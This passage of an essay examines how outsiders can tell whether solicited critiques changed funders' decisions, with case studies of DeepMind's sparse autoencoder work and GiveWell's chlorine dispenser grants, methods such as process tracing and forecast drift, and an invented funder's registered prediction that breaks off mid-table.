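The team called these results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It also cited disappointing results from other papers, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who were on the DeepMind team, co-wrote that paper, so some of this apparently outside evidence was partly the team's own.

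In an online exchange after the announcement, a team member said that the experiment was only one factor, though a more emotionally salient one. The others were failures on different tasks, known defects in the method, and how hard it had been to find convincing uses for it. Readers could easily overestimate the experiment's influence because the team published it alongside the decision. They could make the same mistake with a commissioned review that an organisation published with a new plan.

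Marks, a researcher who took part in the exchange, disputed what the experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a classifier that worked better on new prompts, so the failure might be evidence against interpretability more generally. This objection came too late to influence the decision. But Marks also said he had been using "cranky google doc comments and slack messages" to give his views on which applications to test. Outsiders rarely see such criticism, so they cannot rule out that some of it influenced the team earlier.

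*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, looks back on the decision. In it, the team admitted significant tactical errors in 2024, when it had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely autoencoders reproduced a model's internal state instead of by what people could do with them. The team also credited other researchers with helping it towards its new approach. Outside argument therefore probably had some influence, but the team's detailed explanation rests mostly on test results.

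It is harder to say whether the work stopped. One of the researchers reported that he or she had moved to other topics after the first experiments, and the team planned to study models that reason step by step and models deliberately trained to deceive. But in the same month as the retrospective, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues announced a large new set of autoencoders and related tools, with more than a trillion parameters in total, in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). They said they had built it in response to a surge of work using the method. All six authors had also signed the earlier announcement.

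The release doesn't contradict the announcement, which had said that autoencoders would remain in the team's toolkit and that the team wasn't committing to giving them up. The team had lowered the priority of fundamental research on the method, which is different from releasing something for other researchers to use. The two overlap here, though, because the release included a new way to set up some of the larger models before training. An outsider would be wrong to record the project as "ended", but might miss the change altogether by looking only at releases.

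The decision also did not settle whether the method is worth pursuing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known. Peng, Movva and colleagues accept in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the method may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that it is especially good at finding unknown ones.

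### Trials that taught founders to test their ideas

To judge whether it is unusual for a project to end after a critique, an outsider needs to know how often similar projects end anyway. There seems to be no such figure for AI safety research. In randomised trials, researchers have measured how often start-up founders quit, and that rate can serve as a rough substitute.

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines four trials covering 759 firms in Italy and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned each firm to one of two versions of a free business course. Each instructor taught both versions, and both groups attended the same number of sessions and learned the same techniques, such as customer surveys and experiments. Only the treatment group learned to set out a theory of why its idea should work, derive predictions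 from it, test them and revise its beliefs.

Research assistants then phoned the founders about every four weeks and asked whether they had quit or changed direction. They followed the firms for up to 16 months, or nine months in London, where funding was tighter.

| Trial | Firms | Effect on the chance of quitting (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 | 0.647 |
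| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 | 0.044 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 | 0.084 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 | 0.035 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 | 0.001 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the training had no effect. The combined result is fairly convincing, although the first trial alone would have been inconclusive.

During the follow-up, 34 percent of the firms quit. The two groups were about equal in size, so an effect of 9.8 percentage points implies that about 29 percent of the control group and 39 percent of the treatment group quit. If the training never kept a firm going that would otherwise have quit, it caused about a quarter of the treatment group's exits, and the rest would have happened anyway. So even when an intervention clearly works, most of the exits that follow it may have other causes.

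Changes of direction were harder to measure. Camuffo and colleagues counted a major change in a firm's offering or customers as a radical pivot. The training had no clear effect on the average number of pivots, but it made firms 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice. The average alone would have hidden this. Similarly, an organisation that changes its agenda after every critique may be no more responsive to good arguments than one that changes it once.

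Some trained founders may have abandoned good ideas. The trained firms earned about €7,000 more on average, which is mildly reassuring. But many firms earned nothing and one took in nearly €1.5 million, so a few successes could account for much of the difference.

The evidence also comes from one group of researchers. Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020) reported the first trial separately in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*. FORRT's atlas of replications, under the same title, lists one replication, the 2024 paper by the same lead author. That paper includes the original 116 firms in its total.

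Founders in both groups of the trials got feedback from instructors and peers, so the trials do not measure the effect of criticism. The groups differed in whether founders had learned to treat their plans as claims that evidence could refute. A critique may therefore have less effect on a research group that has never said what would lead it to end a project.

The method would still suit a funder that wanted to measure the effect of reviews. The funder could randomly choose which projects to have reviewed, define "stopped" and "changed direction" beforehand, and ask every project's team the same questions each month. If it followed up only the reviewed projects, it would hear about more of their stops than those of unreviewed projects. It must also follow both groups for the same length of time, because more projects end as time passes.

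The main obstacle is the small number of projects. With quitting rates like those in the trials, a funder would need about 350 projects in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point change in the quitting rate. Coefficient Giving's two AI safety funds listed only 226 public grants in 2025. About 40 projects in each group would be enough if reviews raised the quitting rate by 30 percentage points, but an effect that large seems unlikely.

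### New roles and recruited critics

Hiring someone commits an organisation for longer than publishing a reply does, so it can be a sign that the organisation took a criticism seriously. The best evidence would be a new post that addresses the weakness critics named. For example, an anonymous group of critics faulted Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, for its lack of senior machine learning researchers. If Redwood had then created its first such post and given the new researcher authority over its projects, that would have been fairly good evidence that the criticism had an effect, whereas advertising for another junior engineer would not have been.

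An advertised job may fill a vacancy rather than add a position. After its change of plan, ARIA said it would expand the Safeguarded AI team and hire a new Technical Specialist. But Nora Ammann had been the programme's Technical Specialist before she replaced Dalrymple as director, so the advertisement may partly have been for her replacement.

Changes in the skills listed in job advertisements are also easy to misread. While Open Philanthropy was recruiting for the team that helps it compare causes, the organiser of its AI contest told applicants that they needed no particular background, though some understanding of advanced AI models would help. Most of the team had worked on global health less than a year earlier. The team was new, and the organiser did not connect its staffing with the contest, so a reader could be wrong to see this mix as a response to Thorstad's warning about groupthink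 on the judging panel. Comparing advertisements for the same post from before and after the critique would be more informative.

Some organisations hire people specifically to criticise them. Anthropic has a team whose job is to find ways its methods for making AI safe could fail. This is good evidence that the company wants internal criticism, but it does not show whether any outside critic persuaded it to set up the team.

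An organisation may also hire its critics. There seems to be no well-documented case of a contest entrant later working for the organisation they had criticised, but nobody appears to have published a systematic follow-up of GiveWell's or Open Philanthropy's entrants.

Hiring a contest entrant would be weak evidence that the criticism persuaded the funder, because an entry is also a sample of the entrant's work. Someone who critiques GiveWell's model of water chlorination has done much the same work as a GiveWell researcher, without access to its internal files. GiveWell gave Romer and Romer Present a first prize while rejecting some of their suggestions, and it could also have hired them without accepting those suggestions.

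When an organisation hires a critic, the work it assigns them is more informative than the hire itself. If the critic is asked to rebuild the model they attacked, the organisation probably accepts at least part of the critique. If they are given unrelated work, it may simply have recognised their talent. It also helps to know whether the organisation hires equally able entrants who defended its views. A critic who joins the staff may stop criticising in public, which leaves outsiders with less evidence about whether the original objection was resolved.

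### Who applies

A public critique can change who works at an organisation without persuading anyone already there. Omega, the account behind the critique of Redwood, also wrote about Conjecture, an AI safety company. The critics would not recommend working there until Conjecture addressed their main concerns, though they thought it might still be the best option for a few people who were excited by its approach and could work with little mentorship. They also said they had updated their recommendation, so earlier and later readers may have received different advice.

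On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone claimed that there were almost no examples of criticism clearly mattering. A commenter replied with a guess that this series of critiques had changed who applied to the organisations, but admitted that it was hard to tell. The first person answered that readers had probably reacted too strongly to the critiques, and was much more pessimistic about whether they had done any good. That answer implies that the critiques had some effect, so the two seem to have disagreed mainly about whether the effect was good, and neither gave any figures on applications.

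Criticism may affect hiring in a way the critics did not want. If people who doubt an agenda stop applying, the remaining applicants are more likely to agree with it, and the organisation may become less willing to change the agenda.

Only the organisations could properly check whether a critique affected hiring. They could compare the number and experience of applicants before and after it, and ask people who turned down offers whether they had read it. Critics could ask their readers too, but those who reply are unlikely to be typical of people who might have applied.

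## Whether the change would have happened anyway

An organisation may ask for criticism because it is already under pressure to change. Its budget may have shrunk, its staff may have begun to doubt a programme, or its field may be moving quickly. Any of these could alter its plans even without a useful critique. Estimating the counterfactual therefore starts with listing the other possible causes of the change.

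### Rival explanations

A shortage of money can end a programme without changing anyone's opinion of it, and this explanation is easy to overlook. In July 2022, two months before it announced its contest, GiveWell (2022) wrote that it would probably raise its funding threshold from six to ten times the value of cash transfers. It expected to find up to $750 million of grants that met the old threshold but to raise only $500 million to $600 million, partly because financial markets had fallen. By August, GiveWell's *Changes to our top charity criteria and a new giving option* gave the current threshold as ten times.

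Raising the threshold from six to ten excludes the same programmes as cutting every estimate by 40 percent with the threshold left at six. GiveWell has also described the old threshold as eight, with some grants considered between five and eight. A rise from eight to ten is equivalent to a 20 percent cut. Both cuts are larger than the 5 to 10 percent change that GiveWell expected from the first-prize entry on water chlorination.

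An organisation can also have doubts before it asks for criticism. Isabel Arjmand of GiveWell explained that it had designed the contest to attract critiques particularly likely to change its mind about upcoming funding decisions. That is a sensible use of prize money, but the decisions an organisation regards as open are also the most likely to change without outside criticism, so many changes will follow such a contest that it did not cause.

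Private advisers may make the same point as public critics. The statistician Witold Więcek discussed the chlorination entry in *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions*. The main designer of GiveWell's chlorination model replied in the comments that GiveWell had hired two outside experts, who also worried that the trials might overstate how many deaths chlorination prevents. GiveWell later lowered its main estimate of the reduction in child deaths, before further adjustments, from 14 to 12 percent. Its stated reason was that it had dropped a comparison group from one trial, because researchers had visited those households less often than the others. A reader who didn't know this reason might credit the contest entrants or the experts, depending on which they had heard about.

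When several critics make the same point, removing any one of them may change nothing. GiveWell's contest drew several entries about how it handles uncertainty, and a former employee had already written about a similar problem. If GiveWell adopts a more systematic method, it might have done so without Noah Haber's winning entry, even if it would not have done so without the contest. An outsider should therefore judge Haber's influence by imagining only that entry gone, and the contest's influence by imagining all the entries gone.

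Finally, news can change views across a whole field at once. AI forecasts have shifted so much since 2022 that a contest about AI could easily get credit for a change that nearly every forecaster made.

### The chlorine dispensers

In their 2022 contest entry, Romer and Romer Present argued that Dispensers for Safe Water was less cost-effective than GiveWell thought. GiveWell gave them a first prize and later stopped funding the programme, first in Kenya and then in Malawi and Uganda. Someone who knew only this would probably conclude that the critics had persuaded GiveWell.

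| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | GiveWell recommends up to $64.7 million for the programme, including $8 million for Kenya |
| July–August 2022 | GiveWell raises its threshold to ten times cash |
| Late 2022 | The entry wins a first prize |
| March 2024 | Researchers share data suggesting that far fewer Kenyans use the dispensers than reported |
| August 2024 | GiveWell decides not to renew funding for Kenya |
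| 2025 | Independent surveyors find under 2 million users in Malawi and Uganda, not 5 million |
| By February 2026 | GiveWell has decided not to renew funding for Malawi and Uganda |

GiveWell had doubted the Kenyan programme from the start. *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program* (2022) estimated that the programme was 3.3 to 4.4 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Kenya, below the range GiveWell was then considering. GiveWell wrote that perhaps it should not have funded Kenya. It made an exception because the Kenyan office supported work in the other two countries, and because the programme might become cost-effective alongside in-line chlorination, which treats water automatically as it flows through a system.

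GiveWell published this explanation in October 2022, after it had announced the contest, so the explanation alone does not prove that the doubts came first. The terms of the grant are better evidence. In January, before the contest was announced, GiveWell had given Kenya three years of maintenance funding instead of four, and no money to wind the programme down.

In a later review of the grant, GiveWell said that it had declined to renew Kenya mainly because its threshold had risen. One reason for the original exception had also weakened, because GiveWell had decided not to fund in-line chlorination there. The entry made little difference to Kenya, whose estimates were far below ten times cash both before and after Romer and Romer Present's changes. They had lowered the estimate from 4.4 to 3.9 times cash counting costs and benefits over about ten years, and from 4.6 to 4.4 over the term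 of the grant.

The decision on Malawi and Uganda had a different history. GiveWell had partly funded a Kenyan study of water treatment and child deaths, and its page about that grant dates from April 2021, well before the contest. In villages where the study happened to overlap with Evidence Action's programme, the researchers' data implied that only about a third as many people were drinking chlorinated water as Evidence Action had reported. The comparison was rough because the two sets of data were collected at different times and by different methods.

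Evidence Action therefore surveyed 69 Kenyan villages with its usual method while independent surveyors took a full census of them. Evidence Action's *We're reducing our chlorine dispenser program in Kenya. Here's why* estimated 566,000 users instead of 898,000. The two Kenyan findings led GiveWell to pay about $926,000 for independent surveys in Malawi and Uganda, according to GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action* (2025). None of these steps depended on the contest.

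GiveWell's podcast episode *Following the Data on Dispensers for Safe Water* explains why the earlier counts were too high. Evidence Action's own staff tested household water by matching a shade of pink to a colour wheel. When the charity began requiring photographs of the tests, the measured chlorination rate fell by 20 percentage points. Its staff also seem to have visited too many keen users. About 66 percent of the households they interviewed said they used a dispenser, compared with about 30 percent in the independent survey. Romer and Romer Present had worked from GiveWell's published model and did not question the number of users.

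Even so, the critics' figures and GiveWell's later ones look very similar. The table gives multiples of cash, with costs and benefits counted over the term of the grant.

| Country | GiveWell's model in 2022 | Contest entry, 2022 | GiveWell, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Uganda | 6.3 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Malawi | 7.7 | 6.1 | 5 |
| All three | 6.7 | 5.6 | About 5 |

GiveWell's more precise overall figure for 2025, given in a footnote, is also 5.6, but this seems to be a coincidence. GiveWell's estimate fell mainly because it had lowered its count of users by about 20 percent, while its other changes roughly cancelled out. The entrants had reached 5.6 by recalculating how many deaths chlorination prevents and at what ages, and by discounting future benefits. An outsider who compared only the direction and size of GiveWell's change with what the entrants had proposed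 would have found a nearly perfect match.

The full results from Malawi and Uganda then reduced the estimate much further. In February 2026 GiveWell said a renewal grant there would have been worth about two times cash, when its threshold was by then eight times. If the entry had lowered GiveWell's estimate by 10 percent, the most GiveWell expected, the renewal would have scored about 2.2 without it. Even if GiveWell had accepted the entrants' largest overall cut, 23 percent, the score without it would have been only 2.6. Both scores are well below eight, so the entry cannot have decided the outcome.

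### Testing a causal story against documents

Process tracing is a way to test a causal explanation of a single decision. The investigator works out what records should exist if the explanation is true, and how likely those records would be if it were false.

If a critique changed a grant, the people who decided on the grant should have known about the critique. Political scientists call this a hoop test, meaning a test that a claim must pass to remain plausible. Failing it greatly weakens the claim that the critique changed the grant, but passing it proves little, since staff read many critiques that change nothing.

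Some evidence would be hard to explain unless the criticism had influenced the decision, such as an internal memo, written between the critique and the decision, that recalculates the grant with the critic's correction and recommends a smaller amount. Looking for such evidence is called a smoking-gun test. Failing to find a memo like this is only weak evidence against influence, because most organisations never write one or never release it.

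Bayes' rule shows how much each finding should matter. Suppose an outsider starts with a 30 percent chance that the critique mattered, which is odds of 0.43. The outsider judges that such a memo would turn up in 30 percent of cases where a critique mattered and 5 percent of cases where it did not. The memo is therefore six times likelier if the critique mattered:

0.43 × 6 = 2.57, and 2.57 ÷ (1 + 2.57) = 72 percent

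The next table applies the same calculation to three kinds of evidence. The likelihoods are illustrative.

| Evidence | Likelihood if the critique mattered | Likelihood if it did not | New probability if found | New probability if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critique came before the decision | 100% | 95% | 31% | 0% |
| Decision-makers discussed the critique | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| A memo recalculates the grant with the critic's correction | 30% | 5% | 72% | 24% |

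The first row shows why timing was misleading in the dispenser case. A 2022 contest was almost certain to come before decisions about grants that ran until the end of 2024 or later, whether or not anyone at GiveWell took the entry seriously. Knowing that the contest came first should have raised an outsider's estimate by about one percentage point.

The result depends on the outsider's judgements. If the memo were three times likelier rather than six, the probability would rise to 56 percent instead of 72. If the starting probability were 10 percent, the original memo would raise it only to 40 percent. A second memo copied from the first would add no evidence, so multiplying the odds by six again would wrongly raise the probability to 94 percent.

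In the dispenser case, the most demanding condition is that the decision must depend on something the critique could have changed. The story fails this condition in all three countries because the estimates were too far below the threshold. The list of changes GiveWell made to its water model after the 2022 grant also counts against the story, since it does not mention the contest or the discounting of future benefits. The entrants had wanted a formal statistical method to replace GiveWell's cap on implausibly large effects, but GiveWell kept the cap and raised it, from 5.6 to 10.8 percent for Kenya. The list is weaker evidence than the gap between the estimates and the threshold, because GiveWell did not say who suggested each change, so some could have come from the contest.

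A change of method would also have been a better sign of the entry's influence than a lower estimate. Więcek showed this with the entrants' own figures for Kenya. Combining the figures as the entrants proposed implied that chlorination reduced child deaths by 4.6 percent. Combining them under GiveWell's existing rule implied 8 percent, higher than GiveWell's original estimate of 5.6 percent. GiveWell could therefore have accepted the entrants' figures, kept its own rule, and raised its estimate.

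An investigator should also check when each account was written. In the 2026 podcast, a GiveWell programme officer said the Kenyan census had found usage about 60 percent lower than Evidence Action's monitoring had shown, while GiveWell's written account from 2025 put the reduction in users at 30 to 40 percent. The two figures may refer to different measures. But an investigator with only the podcast would think the Kenyan evidence was much stronger than it looked to GiveWell when it commissioned the later surveys.

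### One cause among several

Contribution analysis is meant for results that have several causes. The evaluator John Mayne developed it for public programmes, whose managers can seldom show that their programme alone produced a result. An investigator sets out how the critique was supposed to change the decision and what else had to be true at each step. The investigator then checks the evidence for each step and for the rival causes, revises the account where it is weak, and finally asks whether the critique was a necessary part of a set of causes that was sufficient as a whole. A dropped match that sets a field on fire is such a part, because the fire needed both the match and the dry grass.

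The Happier Lives Institute's critique lowered GiveWell's estimate for deworming in Lagos from 9.9 to 8.9 times cash, and Lagos no longer met the threshold of ten. Without the critique, Lagos would have stayed close enough to ten for GiveWell to treat it as passing. But even at 8.9, it would have passed under the threshold of six from early 2022 or the threshold of eight from 2026. The 10 percent cut changed the result only because the estimate was already close to the threshold and the threshold was as high as ten. Both the critique and the fall in financial markets that helped to raise the threshold therefore contributed to the result.

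The dispenser programme in Malawi and Uganda is harder to analyse, because either the low number of users or the threshold of eight times cash might have been enough to prevent renewal. If a grant's value is roughly proportional to the number of users, three times as many users would have raised the renewal's score to about six times cash, still below the threshold. With the low number that surveyors found, it would have scored two, which would have failed under the 2022 rules as well.

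The decision would therefore probably have been the same if only the higher threshold had been missing, or only the surveys. A simple counterfactual test could rule out both causes, although together they explain the decision. Contribution analysis handles this better because it looks separately at each set of causes that was sufficient for the decision. The surveys belong to one set and the higher threshold to another, while the contest entry is not a necessary part of either.

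The entry might have mattered if GiveWell had kept its earlier threshold of six. The entrants lowered the programme's overall estimate over about ten years from 7.4 to 5.7 times cash, which would have put it below that threshold. However, GiveWell expected to accept a change of no more than about 10 percent, which would have left the estimate at about 6.7.

The weakness of contribution analysis is that an investigator can fit almost any critique into a plausible set of causes. An organisation that wants its contest to look worthwhile could say that the entries "contributed" to every later decision. To support that claim, it should describe realistic conditions under which removing the critique would have reversed the decision, as it would have in Lagos. The method also does not measure the size of a contribution. All three causes were necessary in Lagos, so there is no obvious way to divide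 the credit among them.

### Comparison with organisations that received no critique

A comparison group shows what happened to similar organisations over the same period. Suppose a funder receives a critique of one research agenda and cuts that agenda's share of its budget from 30 to 20 percent. A similar funder that received no critique goes from 30 to 24 percent. If both would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the critique explains four of the ten points:

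(20 − 30) − (24 − 30) = −4 percentage points

The weak part of this method is its assumption that the two funders' budgets would have changed by the same amount without the critique. An investigator can check this against earlier years. If the budgets had moved together for five years before the critique, the comparison is fairly credible, but if they had often diverged by four points, the result could be chance.

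Evidence Action provides a partial comparison in the dispenser case. Romer and Romer Present had criticised GiveWell's model, but Evidence Action decided by its own rule, that a programme must cost less than $690 for each year of healthy life it saves. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* used the new survey data to put the cost at $1,061 in Malawi and $618 in the part of Uganda where the programme would continue. Evidence Action decided to close the programme in Malawi and keep 55 percent of it in Uganda. So an organisation with a different rule, which the entrants had not addressed, also made large cuts based on the surveys.

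The comparison is imperfect because Evidence Action depended on GiveWell's money, so its decision was partly a response to GiveWell's. When Evidence Action decided to close about half of its Kenyan programme, it cited low usage and falling disease. The second reason resembles the entrants' argument that GiveWell should allow for falling deaths from diarrhoea, but Evidence Action could see child deaths falling where it worked, and it gave no sign that it had taken the idea from the entry.

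Suitable comparison groups are scarce in AI safety. Coefficient Giving is so large that few funders resemble it, and a change in its grants alters which funding requests other funders receive. Other funders can also read a critique published online. If it persuades both the funder it addresses and the comparison funder, subtracting one change from the other makes an influential critique look ineffective.

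An investigator could instead compare programmes within one organisation, for example by checking whether GiveWell revised its analyses of the programmes that entrants to its contest criticised more than its analyses of those they ignored. GiveWell received at least two entries on each of the six cost-effectiveness analyses it had suggested to entrants, so none of the six can serve as an uncriticised comparison. The investigator could compare the six with GiveWell's other analyses, but GiveWell presumably had a reason for choosing those six. Critics also tend to pick the models that look weakest, which the organisation may already be about to revise. Choosing at random which programmes receive a critique would avoid this problem.

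### How far AI forecasts move on their own

For critiques about AI, forecasts by people outside the organisation give a rough measure of how much views were changing regardless of the critique. These forecasts have shifted quickly in both directions.

AI researchers' median date for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports. Users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, also moved their date for a weak form of AGI from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

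Forecasts then moved later for a while. In February 2026 Metaculus users gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2033, under a more demanding definition that includes robotics. That was two years later than they had said a year earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. FutureSearch (2026), a company that tracks the published forecasts of prominent individuals, found that most had moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, moved them later between 2025 and 2026, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

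| Period | Forecasters | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | Surveyed AI researchers | 13 years earlier |
| About a year, to mid-2023 | Metaculus users, weak AGI | Almost 17 years earlier |
| February 2025 to February 2026 | Metaculus users, AGI including robotics | 2 years later |
| January to April 2026 | Individuals tracked by FutureSearch | Earlier, for everyone who revised |

Later evidence agrees with the last row. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed from 20 April to 11 May 2026 expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

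Which side seems to win a contest could therefore depend on when it ran. If a funder had asked for essays on AGI in early 2025 and compared its staff's forecasts from before the contest with those a year later, the sceptics would probably have seemed persuasive. A funder that did the same between January and April 2026 would probably have concluded that the sceptics had failed. Open Philanthropy held its AI contest in 2023, after a year in which outside forecasts had moved by more than a decade. Even if it had published its judges' estimates from before and after, the entries might have explained only a small part of the difference. Carlsmith's unexplained revision in 2022 is hard to attribute to criticism for the same reason.

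The size of the drift depends on the wording of the question. AI Impacts, which runs the researcher surveys, defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its surveys also ask when machines could do the same for every occupation. In 2023 the median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two descriptions sound almost equivalent. Since 2022 the date for tasks had moved by 13 years and the date for occupations by 48. An organisation should measure drift with the same question it asks its own staff.

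Drift can also be expressed in odds, which makes it comparable with the Future Fund's prize thresholds. In February 2025, Metaculus users gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2031. Linear interpolation gives about 37.5 percent by 2029. A year later they gave 25 percent by 2029, so the odds had fallen from 0.60 to 0.33, or 0.56 times their earlier value.

The Future Fund offered $500,000 to anyone who reduced its estimate of the probability of AGI by 2043 from 20 to 10 percent, which multiplies the odds by 0.44. Suppose a fund made the same offer in February 2025 and reached 10 percent a year later. If its odds would have followed those on Metaculus anyway, which changed by a factor of 0.56, the entries were responsible only for the remaining factor, 0.44 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.8. On their own, the entries would have lowered the estimate from 20 to about 17 percent,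 so the fund would have paid mostly for a change that news would have caused without them.

A shift in a forecast stands out only if it is large compared with the variation in shifts among forecasters who saw the same news but not the essays. Suppose those forecasters' shifts over a year follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. About 95 percent of the shifts would then fall within six years of the average shift.

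| Average change among outside forecasters | Change in one judge's date that would stand out |
|---|---|
| 2 years later, as on Metaculus in 2025–26 | More than 8 years later, or more than 4 years earlier |
| 13 years earlier, as in the 2022–23 surveys | More than 19 years earlier, or less than 7 years earlier |

The last cell is the least intuitive. If a judge's forecast for AGI moved only from 2060 to 2055 in 2022–23, while other forecasters' dates moved much earlier, that would be a sign that sceptical essays had some effect, even though the judge now expected AGI sooner. A panel's average would vary less than one judge's forecast, so a smaller shift could count as evidence, but not much smaller if the judges discuss their views and follow the same news.

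A shorter interval makes a contest's effect much easier to see. At the rate of the 2022–23 surveys, the median would move almost ten years over a nine-month contest but only about three months in a week. If judges gave their estimates just before and just after a week of reading, drift would be unlikely to explain even a two-year shift. In the *AI 2027* case, the AI Futures Project removed drift by running both versions of its model on the same data.

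The week would have to be one without major announcements, because a single announcement can make forecasts jump. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) could compare forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model, because the announcement came while its survey of 421 people was open, from November 2024 to January 2025. A contest organiser could make the same comparison by recording the date of every estimate and asking some people who had not read the entries to answer the same questions that week.

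## Predictions written down before the criticism arrives

A funder that asks for critiques of its interpretability grants can credit the critics if it then cuts the grants, or say that the programme survived scrutiny if it keeps them. Because the funder can present either outcome as a success, neither is good evidence that the criticism had an effect.

A registered prediction is a dated, written forecast, made before the criticism arrives, of what the criticism might change and by how much. Registering one keeps the funder from waiting until it knows the result to decide what it would have done without the criticism. The prediction still can't show what the funder would actually have done.

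Researchers have a similar problem when they can choose which of many results to report, so some publish a list of their tests, called a pre-analysis plan, before they see the data. *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker and an analyst who sees the data but reports only selected statistics. A commissioning organisation is in the analyst's position, because it sees everything that changed after a contest and chooses what to mention.

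### What funders have published

No commissioning organisation appears to have published a registered prediction of how solicited criticism would affect its budget or agenda. The Future Fund came closest by publishing its starting probabilities and prize thresholds. Beckstead wrote that a change of view could redirect "hundreds of millions of dollars", but did not say how much money would move at each threshold or how likely he was to reach one. For the 2023 contest, Schukraft and Favaloro gave only the range of their judges' starting estimates. The *AI 2027* team said they expected titotal's critique to leave their median roughly where it was, but only after reading it.

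Some of these funders already had a way to record such predictions. Open Philanthropy staff recommending a grant could fill in an optional section of predictions, each with a confidence level, a date and a space for later scoring. According to *Internal forecasts* (2017, since updated), GiveWell has published forecasts on its grant pages since 2021 and has reviewed the results annually since 2023. Before its 2022 contest, GiveWell could have used the same format to give, say, a 20 percent chance that the entries would lower a top charity's estimate by at least a tenth within a year.

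GiveWell has come close to this at least once. When GiveWell (2018) funded a project to collect academics' forecasts of study results, it listed in advance the questions it would ask afterwards, including whether the forecasts had changed its views on the cost-effectiveness of any programme. A funder need only add a probability, a minimum size for the change and a date to turn that question into a registered prediction.

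The most complete public commitment of this kind concerns a trial rather than a critique. NOVAH, a charity that tries to prevent domestic violence in Rwanda with a radio drama, published *What would make us scale or stop* before it had the results of a randomised trial. The document ties each range of results, as calculated by outside researchers, to a plan for 2027. If the drama reduces the share of couples with physical or sexual violence by 5 to 20 percent, NOVAH will go ahead with a budget of about $550,000. If the reduction is larger, it will spend about $750,000. If the reduction is smaller or not statistically significant, it will pause and then either adapt the programme or close.

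A commenter found a flaw in the rule. The trial is designed to detect a fall of two percentage points, which is 8 percent of a starting rate of 25 percent. A true reduction of 6 or 7 percent would therefore meet NOVAH's threshold but probably not reach statistical significance, and NOVAH would pause a programme that worked. Another commenter doubted that such a young programme should commit itself to a single effect size. A funder that asks for criticism also risks binding itself to a bad rule. NOVAH reduced this risk by deciding that a weak result would lead to a pause and an investigation, not automatic closure.

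### What to write down

A useful registered prediction states the current plan and each area's share of the budget, then the shares the funder expects a year later with and without the criticism exercise. FutureSearch has made paired forecasts like these for 18 grant proposals, estimating each proposal's chance of achieving a stated outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gives nothing and if the donor supplies all the missing money. Nobody can check both forecasts in a pair, because only one situation will occur, but publishing both prevents the forecaster from adjusting the baseline later.

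The funder should also say what finding would change its decision. Fischer and Stein (2021), in *Informing specific decisions with rigorous evidence*, give the example of a minister who will expand a school feeding programme only if there is more than a 70 percent chance that it raises children's height by at least 0.2 standard deviations. She initially puts that chance at 16 percent, and their simulated trial raises it to 33 percent. The trial multiplies her odds by about 2.6, but she still should not expand the programme. If she had not recorded her rule, an observer might think she had ignored the trial.

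Finally, the prediction needs to state how large a change is expected and by what date, and to name a judge. Critics of Open Philanthropy's contest disagreed about whether outsiders could judge what had changed the foundation's mind. A registered prediction mostly avoids that dispute, because an outside judge only has to compare the funder's grants with its prediction.

### A worked example

Suppose an invented AI safety funder, the Larch Fund, is about to commission five reviews of its interpretability programme. It publishes this record:

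| Item | Larch's entry |
|---|---|
| Date of registration | 11 January 2027 |
| Exercise | Five paid reviews, due by 1 March 2027 |
| Current plan | $50 million a year in new grants: 40% for interpretability, 35% for tests of dangerous capabilities, 25% for policy research |
| Interpretability's expected share in the year to 31 March 2028, without the reviews | 36% |
| Expected share with the reviews | 32% |
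| Finding that would change the decision | At least three reviewers conclude that the methods Larch funds detect misbehaviour no better than simple alternatives |
| Size of the change | Interpretability falls to 20%, and the money goes to tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Judge | An outside auditor who sees every grant and reports by 30 April 2028 |

Larch gives the decisive finding a 25 percent chance. Larch expects the share to fall to 20 percent if the finding occurs and to stay at 36 percent if it does not, so the average share with the reviews is 0.75 × 36 + 0.25 × 20 = 32 percent. By this forecast, the reviews will most likely leave the share unchanged, but on average they lower it by four points, or $2 million.

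A forecaster should not expect evidence to move a probability in a particular direction, but a funder can expect reviews to move a budget in one. Bad reviews would lead Larch to cut its interpretability funding, but good reviews would not lead to an increase because Larch already funds every strong proposal it receives.

Larch also forecasts four events so that the auditor can score it. The last two columns show the outcome of each event and the squared error of the forecast that assumed the reviews would go ahead.

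| Event by 31 March 2028 | Chance without reviews | Chance with reviews | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
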